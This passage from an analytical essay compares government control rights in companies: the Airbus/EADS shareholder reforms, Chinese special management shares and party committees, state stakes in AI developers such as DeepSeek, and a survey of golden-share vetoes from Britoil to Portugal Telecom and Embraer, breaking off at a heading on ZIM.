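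Equal French and German stakes were hard to maintain because the private owners wanted to sell. In April 2006 Daimler and Lagardère arranged to cut their stakes by 7.5 percentage points each at the same time. A year later Daimler sold another 7.5% to Dedalus, a group of private and public German investors, without a matching French sale. To preserve the balance, Daimler kept voting the shares it had sold, so it owned 15% of EADS but cast 22.5% of the votes. In March 2010, at a meeting in the German chancellery, Daimler and the investors agreed to continue this arrangement.

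### The failed merger with BAE Systems

In September 2012 EADS and BAE confirmed that they were discussing a merger. EADS's shareholders would own 60% of the combined group and BAE's 40%. The companies proposed to replace both Britain's special share in BAE and the EADS voting pact with new special shares for the British, French and German governments.

The governments could not agree on the ordinary shares. France's 15% of EADS would have become 9% of the merged group. Germany, which was preparing to buy Daimler's shares, wanted a stake equal to France's. Together they would have had 18%, more than the 15% that BAE's articles allowed any one foreign holder. Britain wanted their stakes to be too small to steer the company, partly because BAE sold so much to the Pentagon. France would not promise to stay at 9% because it wanted to be free to buy Lagardère's shares, which would have raised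 its stake to about 13%. By most accounts, Germany also asked for job guarantees and for the head office to be in Munich.

Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, opposed the deal, and the companies abandoned it on 10 October, the deadline under British takeover rules. The proposed special shares would have covered each country's security interests, but the governments disagreed over things that special shares do not provide, such as jobs, headquarters and equal standing with a neighbouring country.

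### The reform of 2012 and 2013

Eight weeks later EADS, its main shareholders and the German state bank KfW agreed to end the founders' pact. EADS (2012) published the main terms on 5 December, and the changes took effect in April 2013 after a shareholder vote. France and Germany would each hold about 12% and Spain about 4%, while Daimler and Lagardère would be free to sell their shares. DW's *New EADS shareholdings* (2012) reported that the German government would own a direct stake for the first time.

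| Holder | End of 2011 | Target set in December 2012 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 22.4%, with Lagardère | 12% | 11% |
| Germany | 22.4%, through Daimler and its partners | 12% | 11% |
| Spain | 5.5% | 4% | 4% |
| Others | 49.8% | Over 70% | 74% |

France held more shares than planned, so it agreed to place about 3% of the company in a Dutch foundation, where the shares carried no votes. Germany held less than planned. KfW and other German public bodies acquired 10.2%, and EADS planned to buy back and cancel up to 15% of its shares. Cancelling the full 15% would have raised the German stake to 12% without another purchase. EADS cancelled only about 53 million shares in 2013, some 6% of the total, which helps explain why the German stake is still nearer 11%.

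France, Germany and Spain must keep their combined votes below 30%, the level at which they would have to bid for the whole company. They were close to that limit at first. *The French Government* (2013), a notification in the register of the Dutch regulator AFM, lists France with 112.1 million shares in April 2013 but 243.6 million votes, about 29% of the total. The vote count probably includes the votes of Germany and Spain, because the register treats partners in a voting agreement as one group.

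No shareholder outside the states' group may hold more than 15% of Airbus, alone or with others. The group is exempt because its holding predates the rule. Under the company's articles (Airbus, 2021), a holder must give up any "excess shares" above 15%, and a Dutch foundation exists to take them. The limit applies to buyers of any nationality, unlike the one at Rolls-Royce.

The reform also changed who chooses the board. A committee of directors proposes all twelve members, and the shareholders elect them. At least eight must be independent of the company and its main shareholders, and most must be EU nationals. No shareholder or group of directors has a veto. FlightGlobal (2012) reported that Paris and Berlin gave up their vetoes over management decisions in the reform. Enders said that managers would run the business "without any outside interference from specific shareholders".

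### What the states still agree among themselves

France, Germany and Spain replaced the old pact with a shorter agreement. It gives them no right to name directors or take part in running the company, but it governs how they vote. France and Germany promise to support one Spanish director put forward by SEPI, provided the candidate is independent. If either France or Germany objects to a change in the articles, all three states vote against it.

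A future board might want to change an article that needs 75% of the votes, with Germany in favour and France opposed. France's 11% alone could not defeat the change at a well-attended meeting, but the agreement requires Germany and Spain to vote with France. The three states' combined 26% is enough to block the change even if every other shareholder votes in favour. Where the threshold is two thirds, they can still block a change if turnout is below 78%. The agreement therefore gives France and Germany, with 11% each, something close to a golden share over the company's constitution.

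The rest of the agreement deals with the risk that one state might leave:

- A state that wants to sell must first offer its shares to the others.
- If a state sells control of the company that holds its shares, the others may buy them.
- If France and Germany sell out together, Spain may sell on the same terms.
- Arbitrators in The Hague settle disputes under Dutch law.

Under a separate agreement between France and Germany, a state that ends the voting group without good cause loses its exemption from the 15% limit. It regains the exemption only if the other state's votes stay below 3% for three months.

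### The defence companies

The December 2012 terms also provided for "national defence companies". EADS put its sensitive French military assets into one subsidiary and the German ones into another. Each subsidiary has three outside directors, whom the government concerned must approve. They may not work for the group or have significant business with it, and the German directors may not be civil servants.

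The government can reject a candidate but cannot propose one. This limit may matter little in practice, since a determined ministry could keep rejecting names until it got someone it liked. Two of the three outside directors in each subsidiary must also sit on the main board, so four of the twelve people who oversee all of Airbus, including civil aircraft, need approval from the French or German government. If either security agreement ends, France or Germany may propose two directors for the main board, and all three states must do their best to get them elected.

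France has a stronger right over ballistic missiles. It can veto certain changes and then buy the business if anyone acquires more than 15% of the parent, or if the company considers selling the missile assets. A similar agreement covers France's airborne nuclear weapons, which involve the missile maker MBDA. Britain's special share in Rolls-Royce includes no right to buy. EADS promised Spain only that it would negotiate a security agreement.

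Confining these rights to defence also made legal sense, because EU law gives governments more freedom over arms production than over airliners.

### Has Airbus become a normal company?

Outside investors own 74% of Airbus, and 11 of its 12 directors at the end of 2025 were independent by the company's own test, according to Airbus' *Information Notice 2026* (2026). Airbus' *Annual General Meetings* explains that every share has one vote. France gets no double votes for its long-held shares because Airbus is a Dutch company and the Florange law does not apply to it. The 2025 dividend of €3.20 a share, the same for all shareholders, brought France and Germany roughly €280 million each.

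The board now makes the decisions that governments used to fight over. Airbus' *Powers* lists those that need a qualified majority, including the choice of chairman and chief executive, moving the headquarters, strategic alliances and investments above €800 million. At least ten directors must take part, so the meeting could not decide if all four state-approved directors stayed away. Their absence could only delay a decision, however, because eight directors are enough at a second meeting.

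Airbus kept a balance between French and German leaders in its top two posts after the rules requiring national balance had ended. Enders, a German, ran the company under a French chairman, Denis Ranque, until 2019. Guillaume Faury, a Frenchman, succeeded Enders, and René Obermann, a German, became chairman a year later. The pattern is hard to attribute to chance, though investors might have chosen the same people on merit.

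Amparo Moraleda, a Spaniard, succeeded Obermann as chair on 1 October 2026. She is the first chair from outside France and Germany (Hepher, 2026, *Selon certaines sources, les nominations au conseil d'administration d'Airbus*, Reuters). Analysts quoted in The Corner's *Airbus strengthens Spain’s position within consortium* still treated the appointment as a gain for Spain.

Choosing the next chief executive will be a harder test. Faury's term runs until April 2028, and Hepher's sources expect a decision in 2027. The most likely successor is Lars Wagner, the German head of the airliner business. If he gets the job while Moraleda is in the chair, it will be the first time since 2000 that no Frenchman has held either of the top two posts. Martel (2026), in *Airbus : de plus en plus allemand et de moins en moins français*, already complained that Germans run finance, personnel, commercial aircraft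 and defence. She did not call any of these appointments illegitimate in itself, but argued that together they had shifted the company's centre of gravity. The board, however, had four French directors and three Germans once Christophe Fouquet, the French chief executive of the chip-equipment maker ASML, had taken Obermann's seat.

Airbus is managed much like an ordinary listed company, but its ownership is unusual. Shareholders in an ordinary listed company can sell it to the highest bidder. At Airbus, the 15% limit on shareholdings prevents this, and the states can probably keep that limit in place. This is arguably the best part of the arrangement for the states, because it protects the company from a takeover without requiring them to own most of it. The disadvantage for other shareholders is that nobody can offer them a premium for control.

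### Does ring-fencing give the states enough?

The argument for ring-fencing is that it limits a government's power to the activities it must control, leaving out those it would merely like to influence. France can keep its missiles out of foreign hands without having a say in where Airbus builds airliners. Other shareholders accept a veto more easily if it covers a small, defined part of the business. Commercial aircraft brought in 70% of Airbus's revenue in 2025, and the whole defence and space division only 18%.

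But besides ring-fencing, France and Germany kept their shares and required two directors from each defence company to sit on the main board. Whatever success the model has had is therefore weak evidence that a state could do without any foothold in the parent company. A foothold matters because the parent decides how much money its subsidiaries get and, as at Rolls-Royce, a veto over sales cannot make it invest.

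Governments also may not be able to rely on those directors for information. The directors have a duty to the company, and Germany's exception allowing board members to report business secrets covers those whom a public authority has placed on the board, but probably not those it has only approved.

A ring-fence also does not help governments to start something new. In 2017 France and Germany launched a joint fighter aircraft, the centre of a programme that might have cost more than €100 billion. Airbus was to build it with Dassault Aviation, the French maker of the Rafale fighter. Dassault claimed the lead and a larger share of the work, while Germany insisted on equal shares. In June 2026 Emmanuel Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, accepted that the companies would not agree and gave up the aircraft, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsch-französisches Kampfjet-Projekt FCAS gescheitert*.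 By October Airbus was looking at the rival British, Japanese and Italian project, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026).

The 2013 reform is not to blame for this. Dassault is a separate company controlled by its founding family, so a French or German minister on the Airbus board could not have ordered it to share the work. Under the old pact, the governments had far more power at EADS and still failed to agree on the BAE merger. They influence new projects mainly through money. They order the military aircraft, and at the end of 2012 EADS owed European governments €6.1 billion in refundable advances, which are loans that help to develop new aircraft.

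A planned space company will reopen the bargaining over control. In October 2025 Airbus, Thales of France and Leonardo of Italy signed a preliminary agreement to combine their space businesses. Airbus (2025) presented the combined company as a future partner for "national sovereign space" programmes. The Italian state is Leonardo's largest shareholder, and the French state is a major shareholder in Thales. Germany would depend on a company in which France and Italy had interests through Thales and Leonardo, so it is likely to want at least the approval rights it has over the German defence company.

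## State shares and Communist Party committees in Chinese companies

In China, a state fund can get a director and a say over content at a private internet company by buying 1% of one subsidiary. This kind of stake is called a special management share. Its terms are usually unpublished, unlike the main terms of governments' special rights at Airbus. The Communist Party also has its own organisations, called party committees, inside companies. In many state-owned companies, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does.

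### From state media to private platforms

Special management shares began as a way for the state to reduce its ownership of companies. Xi Jinping's 2013 reform agenda proposed that the state keep small holdings in companies where it gave up its majority. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* dates the use of these shares to 2015 and describes them as a tool for reforming state-owned enterprises. Egypt Independent reports that the aim was to strengthen control over state-backed media companies, which later opened to private investors. Both accounts may be right, since British ministers also wanted to bring private money into their companies while keeping a veto.

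The government then applied the idea to companies it had never owned. In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, ordered all online news providers to adopt the "special management" system, according to Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024). Between 2018 and 2022 state bodies took 1% stakes in several popular platforms, including the social network Weibo and the business news site 36Kr.

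Licensing rules explain why special management shares were first used in news. Traditional media in China have a sponsor unit that answers for their compliance with government requirements. Digital media need a licence but not necessarily a sponsor unit. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* explains that this let private companies into the market and gave them more discretion over what to remove. A special management share gives a state body a role inside a company that has no sponsor unit.

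Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025) quotes media sociologist Angela Xiao Wu's argument that many private platforms "conceded certain decision-making powers to the state" to obtain streams of news data. The state is still the majority owner of most Chinese news media, so platforms that want their news have few other suppliers. The state also licenses these platforms and owns part of them.

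A government that can already punish a platform by withdrawing its licence probably also wants a share because withdrawal is a blunt tool. Closing an app with hundreds of millions of users is a drastic penalty for a badly chosen headline, and the regulator usually sees the headline after the users do. A government-appointed director hears about plans earlier and can influence who runs the content department.

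### Why the state buys into a subsidiary

The state usually buys shares in a Chinese subsidiary rather than in the listed parent. At Weibo, for example, investors on the Nasdaq and Hong Kong exchanges own shares in Weibo Corporation, a Cayman Islands company. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet content businesses, so the Cayman company owns no shares in the Chinese companies that hold the licences. It controls them by contract.

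Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names the owners of the main one, Beijing Weimeng Technology. Four employees of Weibo and its parent, Sina, together hold 99%, and WangTouTongDa, which the report calls "a third-party minority stake holder", holds the other 1%. Weibo's 2021 listing document on HKEXnews shows the same 1% stake and says that Weimeng holds the internet content licence, the online culture permit and Weibo's domain names.

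The companies Weibo controls in this way brought in 85.9% of its revenue in 2025. The state's 1% is therefore a direct stake in the company Weibo most depends on, in which foreign investors have no stake. If the state had bought 1% of the Cayman company instead, it would have been one small shareholder among many, under foreign law. Weibo warns that no court has tested its contracts and that disputes over them would go to arbitration in China.

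### ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary

The best-documented special management share is in ByteDance, which owns TikTok, its Chinese sister app Douyin and the news app Jinri Toutiao. In April 2021 a fund connected with the CAC and two other state groups paid 2 million yuan for 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the subsidiary that holds the licences for Douyin and Toutiao. The Financial Times saw the subsidiary's charter, in a report carried by the NZ Herald. The price valued the subsidiary at 200 million yuan, or about $31 million, so the state was plainly buying rights rather than seeking a return.

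The state groups bought the stake through a company called WangTouZhongwen, which can nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors. The seat went to Wu Shugang, a party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary.

Wu has a say in strategy and investment plans, mergers, the distribution of profits, and the appointment and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters, but not on content. The subsidiary needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who is in charge of censorship, and he can chair its content safety committee or choose who does. The board must meet at least once a quarter and whenever he proposes a meeting.

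The report says Wu can appoint the editor-in-chief, but the clause it quotes only requires his approval, which gives him a veto. The other two directors cannot dismiss the current editor without Wu, even if they want one who will take down fewer posts, so he can protect an editor he trusts from dismissal. If the post falls vacant, neither he nor they can fill it alone. The seat on the content committee gives more power than this veto, because whoever chairs the committee can set its agenda.

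Wu's 1% stake therefore comes with powers to block, to act and to be informed, whereas the special share in Rolls-Royce is mostly a veto. He is both a director and the holder of the veto, roles that are split between two officials at U.S. Steel. Like the British government's directors at Anglo-Persian Oil, he can refuse consent as a board member, but there is no known procedure for appealing against his decision.

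In 2022 ByteDance renamed the subsidiary Douyin Information Service to distance its Chinese business and Wu from its global products. ByteDance said the unit had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". The charter is consistent with that, since Wu's powers apply to the subsidiary. But ByteDance needs the subsidiary's licences to operate Douyin in China, so the government can put pressure on the group without any formal right over TikTok. Angela Xiao Wu concludes that the state's shares have ended up limiting Chinese platforms' ability to profit from global markets, which mainly hurts the companies.

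### Alibaba, Tencent and the choice of shareholder

On 4 January 2023 an entity under the investment fund of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) acquired 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, a subsidiary of the e-commerce group Alibaba. People involved in the deal said the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video service Youku and its web browser, UCWeb. The subsidiary gained a director named Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official.

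Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, was then discussing a similar stake in one of its main Chinese operating companies. Asia Fund Managers expected this to increase government control over WeChat and Tencent Video. According to the NZ Herald, Tencent contested only which government entity would hold the stake, and wanted one from Shenzhen, its home city, instead of the Beijing fund. The streaming service Bilibili was pushing for a state entity from Shanghai. The companies had reason to prefer a city government, which probably worries more than a national censor about the taxes and jobs a local company provides.

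| Group | Where the state's 1% is | Holder | Rights reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | WangTouTongDa | A director, vetoes and a say over content |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | WangTouZhongwen | One of three directors, approval of the editor-in-chief, and the content committee |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | Main Chinese company | Beijing Radio and Television Station | Not published |
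| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao | Entity under the CAC's fund | A director |
| Tencent | A main Chinese company, under discussion in January 2023 | Undecided at the time | Undecided at the time |

The entry for Weibo relies on what the law professor Angela Zhang told Global Finance she had observed at Sina and ByteDance. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups to demand a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, so the unpublished deals probably have similar terms.

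### How party committees work

Party committees are much more common than special management shares and do not require a shareholding. The party's constitution requires a party organisation wherever at least three full members work. Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for the organisation's activities. A small private company may do this by offering a meeting room and time off for study sessions.

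The party's constitution says that the committee in a state-owned company discusses and decides major issues. It gives the party organisation in a private company more limited duties, such as guiding the company to obey the law, leading the trade union and promoting the company's healthy development. These duties do not include a vote on the board or a veto over its decisions.

Since 2015 the party has wanted state-owned companies to write its role into their charters. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, see the policy partly as a counterweight to the additional private capital Xi was bringing into these companies at the time. The policy formalised existing practice, because party committees already handled managers' appointments, promotions and discipline, and senior executives belonged to the party. In 2017 SASAC, the commission that holds the central government's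 shares in 96 corporate groups, circulated model clauses. The most important one requires the board to consult the party committee before making major decisions.

For example, a state-owned power company may want to buy a coal mine. Under the model clause, the party committee discusses the purchase before the board votes on it. The board still legally makes the decision. But if its chairman is also the party secretary and five of its nine directors sit on the committee, those five must follow the committee's decision as party members, and the other four cannot outvote them. Much of the committee's influence comes from this overlap in membership. Without it, the board could consider the committee's view and reject it.

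French ministries also tended to settle the state's position before a board met, but this was an informal habit, whereas the Chinese clause makes prior discussion part of the company's constitution.

SASAC has its own party committee and consults party organisations when it appoints and rotates the leaders of its companies and sets their pay. Lin and Milhaupt contrast SASAC with Temasek, the Singaporean state's holding company, which has a clear commercial purpose and protection from political influence, some of it in the national constitution. Temasek is close to arm's-length ownership, in which ministers leave business decisions to an independent board, while the Chinese system is deliberately designed to do the opposite.

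### What companies wrote into their charters

Lin and Milhaupt measured how far companies followed the policy. They searched filings from January 2015 to December 2018 for all 3,446 non-financial companies with yuan-denominated shares listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. They checked the charters and minutes by hand and recorded which of ten model clauses each company had adopted. By the end of 2018, 1,046 companies, or 30%, had written the party into their charters.

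The policy was mandatory for state-owned companies, yet about 13% of those under the central government and 9% of those under local governments had not complied. Nearly 6% of private companies amended their charters although the policy did not apply to them. The table gives the percentage of amended charters that contain each clause.

| Clause | State-owned | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
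| Follow the party's constitution | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Fund party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Board consults the committee first | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee first | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| Party may nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Set up a party discipline committee | 75.8% | 22.1% |
| Top executives also sit on the committee | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| Chairman is also party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |
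| Full-time deputy party secretary | 27.4% | 3.5% |

The percentages for private companies look high because they leave out the great majority that changed nothing. About 53 of the roughly 2,400 private companies in the sample, or roughly 2%, promised that the board would consult the party committee, compared with about two thirds of state-owned companies.

State-owned companies were less likely to adopt the clauses if they had large outside shareholders or if several layers of companies stood between them and the state. Private companies were most likely to adopt them if a director or the chief executive had held a government or party post above a certain rank. These are correlations, and adopters differed from other companies in other ways too. For instance, state-owned adopters were larger and had more debt.

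Outside shareholders could sometimes resist. A Chinese company needs two thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting to amend its charter. In January 2017 Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-owned company, put its party clauses to the vote and fell short. SASAC then temporarily suspended such amendments at companies where the state owned less than two thirds of the shares. The company tried again in May and won almost unanimously. A separate study of 3,537 listed companies over the same four years, summarised on Oxford Law Blogs (2021), found resistance from both outside shareholders and the managers of state-owned companies.

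The data cover only what company charters say. A company may consult its party committee without having the consultation clause, or have the clause and treat it as a formality. The figures for private companies are also probably out of date, because in December 2019 the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, called on private companies for the first time to set up party committees.

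The effect of party clauses on a company's profits, share price, employment or compliance with the law is much less certain. Lin and Milhaupt treat the effect on performance as an open question. It is hard to answer because companies did not adopt the clauses at random. If private companies with party clauses later did well, their political connections could explain both the clauses and the success. A convincing study would compare companies that had to adopt the clauses for reasons unrelated to their prospects with similar companies that did not.

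Chen and Lin (2021), in *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies*, examine how Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong reacted to the policy, and argue that the market's response depends on how stakeholders interact. Investors in Hong Kong can usually sell their shares, which may discourage companies from adopting the strictest clauses but does not give investors any influence over the party committee.

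### Control, loyalty or regulatory peace

The evidence is mixed on whether the party seeks and gets tight control of companies. The strongest evidence that it does comes from state-owned companies, where the party has a say in choosing managers and in their decisions. ByteDance's charter also gives one director a veto over censorship matters that the majority cannot override. But three years after a mandatory policy began, more than 100 listed state-owned companies had ignored it, and only 41% of those that complied agreed that managers would consult the committee. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that the state has less control over its own companies than people assume, and more influence over private ones.

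Private companies' charters look more like displays of loyalty. Private companies that added party clauses adopted, on average, 92% of the symbolic ones but only 25% of those on decisions and 16% of those on personnel. A company that promises to follow the party's constitution pleases officials while giving up little control. However, a private company that depends on officials for licences and loans may find it hard to reject its party committee's advice, whatever its charter says. A charter without a consultation clause is therefore weak evidence that a company is independent of the party.

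Companies may also accept the state's shares to avoid something worse. Beijing had spent about two years punishing technology companies before the Alibaba deal, and Global Finance presents the state's stakes as an alternative to that crackdown. When a government body asks for a stake, selling it is close to a condition of staying in business. Tencent and Bilibili tried to choose who would hold theirs, which suggests that they saw the sale as hard to refuse. The timing does not show that regulators treated companies more gently after they sold a stake, and a company that gives up a board seat has no contract entitling it to gentler treatment.

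Control best explains the state's role in state-owned companies and its censorship of private platforms. Loyalty explains most Party provisions in private companies' charters, and the wish for regulatory peace explains why platforms sell the state 1% stakes. The legal text is a poor measure of the state's power in all of these cases. The Chinese government has other ways to stop a private company, so its shares give it information and make its existing power easier to use. The system also makes investing harder, and an analyst quoted by Egypt Independent warned that Americans and other foreigners would struggle to carry out due diligence because it is so opaque.

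### State money in AI developers

State investors have become common in Chinese AI. The data company PitchBook counted fewer than ten AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), an Indonesian article based on reporting by Fortune. The AI start-ups Moonshot AI and StepFun each raised hundreds of millions of dollars from both state and private Chinese investors. The headline of Chen (2026), *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, describes the same trend. Private companies still do most of the innovating, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), although the state has set up an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups.

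These counts are weak evidence of reserved powers, because a state fund may invest on the same terms as other investors. DeepSeek is the most informative case. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who wants to build AGI, funded the company from his hedge fund and took no outside money until June 2026. It then raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Li (2026), *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*.

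Liang himself put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek. ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* collects press reports on the investment terms. Tencent, the battery maker CATL, the retailer JD.com and other commercial investors bought into a partnership that Liang controls. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The state-owned National AI Industry Investment Fund invested about 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek. It received voting rights and can sell at any time.

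The state fund has a privileged position but few votes. At the reported valuation, 1 billion yuan buys about a quarter of 1% of DeepSeek, while Liang keeps about 84%, enough to win any ordinary vote, and any vote that needs two thirds, without the fund. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, also stresses Liang's control. The fund would have real power only if its agreement also gave it, for example, a veto or a director. ciw.news mentions a "seat" in its summary, but the details it reports cover only votes and the right to sell, neither of which resembles Wu Shugang's powers at ByteDance.

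The reports also disagree about the state's role in the funding. In May the Indonesian article said that DeepSeek's first state money had come through a different fund, which invests in semiconductors. In June The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) reported that the AI fund was finalising its talks. The later accounts are probably more reliable because they describe a finished deal. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports a DeepSeek round of nearly $16 billion, more than twice the June figure, and says that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. If that was a later round, the state's stake may have grown.

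ByteDance and Alibaba also develop AI models, but the known terms of the state's shares in them concern news, video and a web browser. The CAC's fund has a small stake in SenseTime, an AI company that started in image recognition, but the fund's rights there are not public.

Under the three-member rule, almost any large AI developer in China should have a party organisation, but this does not show what the organisation does. The reports on DeepSeek's funding do not mention one, or suggest that a party committee reviews decisions about training a model or releasing its weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run it. Chinese officials could still intervene in these decisions through regulation or by telephoning Liang.

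## When governments used, threatened or waived their vetoes

Governments seldom use a golden share to formally veto a decision. Ten well-known deals or disputes between 1987 and 2025 tested a government's reserved powers over a company and reached an outcome. The government formally refused consent in only two of them, and both times it was Portugal's. An eleventh case, a German bid for the Israeli shipping line ZIM, was still undecided at the start of October 2026.

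Several of the older cases come from *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study by the economics consultancy Oxera for the European Commission. Oxera took them mostly from journals and press reports, and it warns that governments do not usually publicise their use of such rights. The list is therefore incomplete and favours cases that made the news.

In the table, a formal veto is an official refusal of consent. A threat means the government signalled it would refuse, and the company or bidder gave way before it did. Bargained consent means the government agreed in return for promises or changes to the deal. A waiver means the government consented, or gave up its veto right, without any reported conditions.

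| Company | Year | Event | What the government did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britoil (UK) | 1987–88 | Takeover bid by BP | Bargained consent | BP bought Britoil |
| Jaguar (UK) | 1989 | Ford wanted to buy the company | Waiver | Ford bought Jaguar |
| National Power (UK) | 1996 | Interest from an American utility | Threat | No bid |
| BT (UK) | 1997 | BT's own bid for the American company MCI | Waiver | MCI went to another buyer |
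| Elf Aquitaine (France) | 1999 | Merger talks with Italy's ENI | Threat, reportedly | Elf went to the French company TotalFina |
| Telefónica (Spain) | 2000 | Merger talks with the Dutch company KPN | Threat, reportedly | Talks collapsed |
| Cimpor (Portugal) | 2000 | Joint bid by Holderbank and Secil | Formal veto, twice | Bid failed |
| Portugal Telecom | 2010 | Sale of its stake in Vivo to Telefónica | Formal veto | Sale four weeks later at a higher price |
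| Embraer (Brazil) | 2019 | Sale of 80% of its airliner business to Boeing | Bargained consent | Boeing withdrew in 2020 |
| U.S. Steel (US) | 2025 | Plan to stop work at Granite City | Threat | Company dropped the plan |
| ZIM (Israel) | 2026 | Takeover bid by Hapag-Lloyd | Undecided, with most official bodies opposed | Buyers revising their offer |

That makes four threats, two formal vetoes, two bargained consents and two waivers. Two of the threats, Elf and Telefónica, are uncertain because Oxera hedges the reports behind them. Without them, each type would have two cases. Oxera also mentions two cases that are too unclear to classify. The Italian government allegedly tried and failed to stop Olivetti from taking over Telecom Italia in 1999. Oxera reports that the French government prevented the French state company EDF from buying the Spanish power company Hidrocantábrico, but it may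 have meant the Spanish government.

Routine consents are also missing, such as the British government's 2002 agreement to looser ownership limits at Rolls-Royce. Including them would make consent by far the most common outcome.

### British bargains and waivers

The British government sold Britoil, a North Sea oil producer based in Glasgow, in the early 1980s because it no longer wanted to run the company, but it kept a special share. The share allowed the government to outvote the other shareholders if a bidder gained control, though it did not stop anyone from buying ordinary shares. BP began buying Britoil's shares in December 1987. It could therefore have owned Britoil while ministers controlled it.

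The Treasury at first opposed BP's takeover of Britoil, but it accepted assurances about Britoil's operations in Scotland and let the deal proceed in February 1988. Oxera cites two legal scholars who claim that the government could not have blocked the takeover because the golden share clause was badly worded. If so, the assurances were probably the best the government could get, but after the takeover ministers had to rely on BP to honour them. Nippon Steel's promises to the US government are stronger because U.S. Steel's charter forbids the company to cut the promised investment without the government's consent.

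The government's special share in Jaguar was meant to protect a 15% limit on any one shareholder's stake until the end of 1990. In 1989 the carmaker was negotiating to sell a minority stake to General Motors, while Ford wanted to buy the whole company. At the end of October Nicholas Ridley, the trade secretary, announced that he would not keep the limit in place for the remaining 14 months. Ford bid within days. Jaguar's shareholders still had to vote to remove the limit from the company's articles of association.

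In the Jaguar case, the government appears to have waived its veto in 1989 rather than threatened to use it. The waiver favoured Ford, because General Motors' plan for a minority stake depended on nobody else being able to buy Jaguar outright. Oxera dates the case to 1987 and repeats a claim that the government threatened to use its golden share to favour Ford over General Motors.

The clearest case of a threatened veto involved the British electricity generators. In April 1996 the government blocked bids by National Power and PowerGen for two regional electricity suppliers because of concerns about competition. By then National Power was itself a possible target for the American utility Southern Company, which had bought another regional supplier the year before. In May the government announced that it would keep its golden shares in the generators until competition was fully established.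 The merger idea was dropped early, so no minister had to refuse consent. According to the legal scholar Aileen McHarg, cited by Oxera, this was the only time up to 1998 that the British government had stopped a takeover altogether by threatening to use a golden share.

A golden share can also hinder a company's expansion abroad, as BT's did. The government had meant the share to keep foreigners out of BT, but dropped it in 1997 to avoid political and regulatory trouble over BT's attempt to buy MCI, an American telephone company.

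### The two Portuguese vetoes

Cimpor was Portugal's largest cement maker. The state had sold most of its shares but kept the right to authorise any holding above 10%, in order to "safeguard the financial interests of Portugal". On 15 June 2000 the Swiss company Holderbank and the Portuguese cement maker Secil made a joint bid for Cimpor, on condition that the government gave up its special rights. The finance minister rejected their application on 6 July and a second one in August. The European Commission declared both decisions illegal in November.

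National security is an unlikely reason to veto a cement deal, and one of the two bidders was Portuguese. The government's refusal fits the financial purpose it had given for its veto right, but that purpose could justify blocking almost any deal.

Portugal Telecom and Telefónica of Spain jointly controlled Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile phone company. In less than two months, Telefónica raised its offer for Portugal Telecom's half of the joint holding from €5.7 billion to €7.15 billion. On 30 June 2010, about 74% of the votes at a meeting of Portugal Telecom's shareholders favoured selling, but the Portuguese government used its 500 special shares to veto the sale because it considered the Brazilian business vital to the company's future.

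Eight days later the European Court of Justice ruled that the special rights were unlawful. On 28 July Portugal Telecom agreed to sell for €7.5 billion and arranged to buy a stake in Oi, another Brazilian telephone company.

After the veto, Telefónica paid €350 million more, about 5%, and Portugal Telecom stayed in Brazil, so the government's supporters could call the veto a success. But Telefónica had already raised its offer by €1.45 billion before the veto, and it might have paid more to any board that held out. Portugal Telecom's purchase of a stake in Oi also turned out badly, and Oi sought protection from its creditors in 2016. Ministers could not have foreseen all of that, but they based their veto on a judgment about business strategy, and they had no obvious advantage over the shareholders in making it.

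### Embraer and Boeing

Brazil's golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer lets the government veto changes of control and decisions about military programmes. When news of talks with Boeing came out in December 2017, the government made clear that it would not accept the sale of the whole company. Boeing and Embraer then planned a new company for airliners, in which Boeing would buy an 80% stake for $4.2 billion. Embraer would keep its defence business and remain Brazilian.

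Jair Bolsonaro's government announced on 10 January 2019 that it would not use Brazil's golden share in Embraer to veto Boeing's purchase of a controlling stake in the company's commercial aircraft business. Boeing abandoned the purchase in April 2020, during the collapse in air travel, and the two companies blamed each other.

The golden share affected the design of the deal more than the final decision. By January 2019 the companies had removed the parts that Brazil would probably have refused, which a record of the government's consent alone would not show. Brazil concentrated on military work, as with the ring-fenced missile business at Airbus, and was prepared to let a foreign company control the airliners.

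### The bid for ZIM

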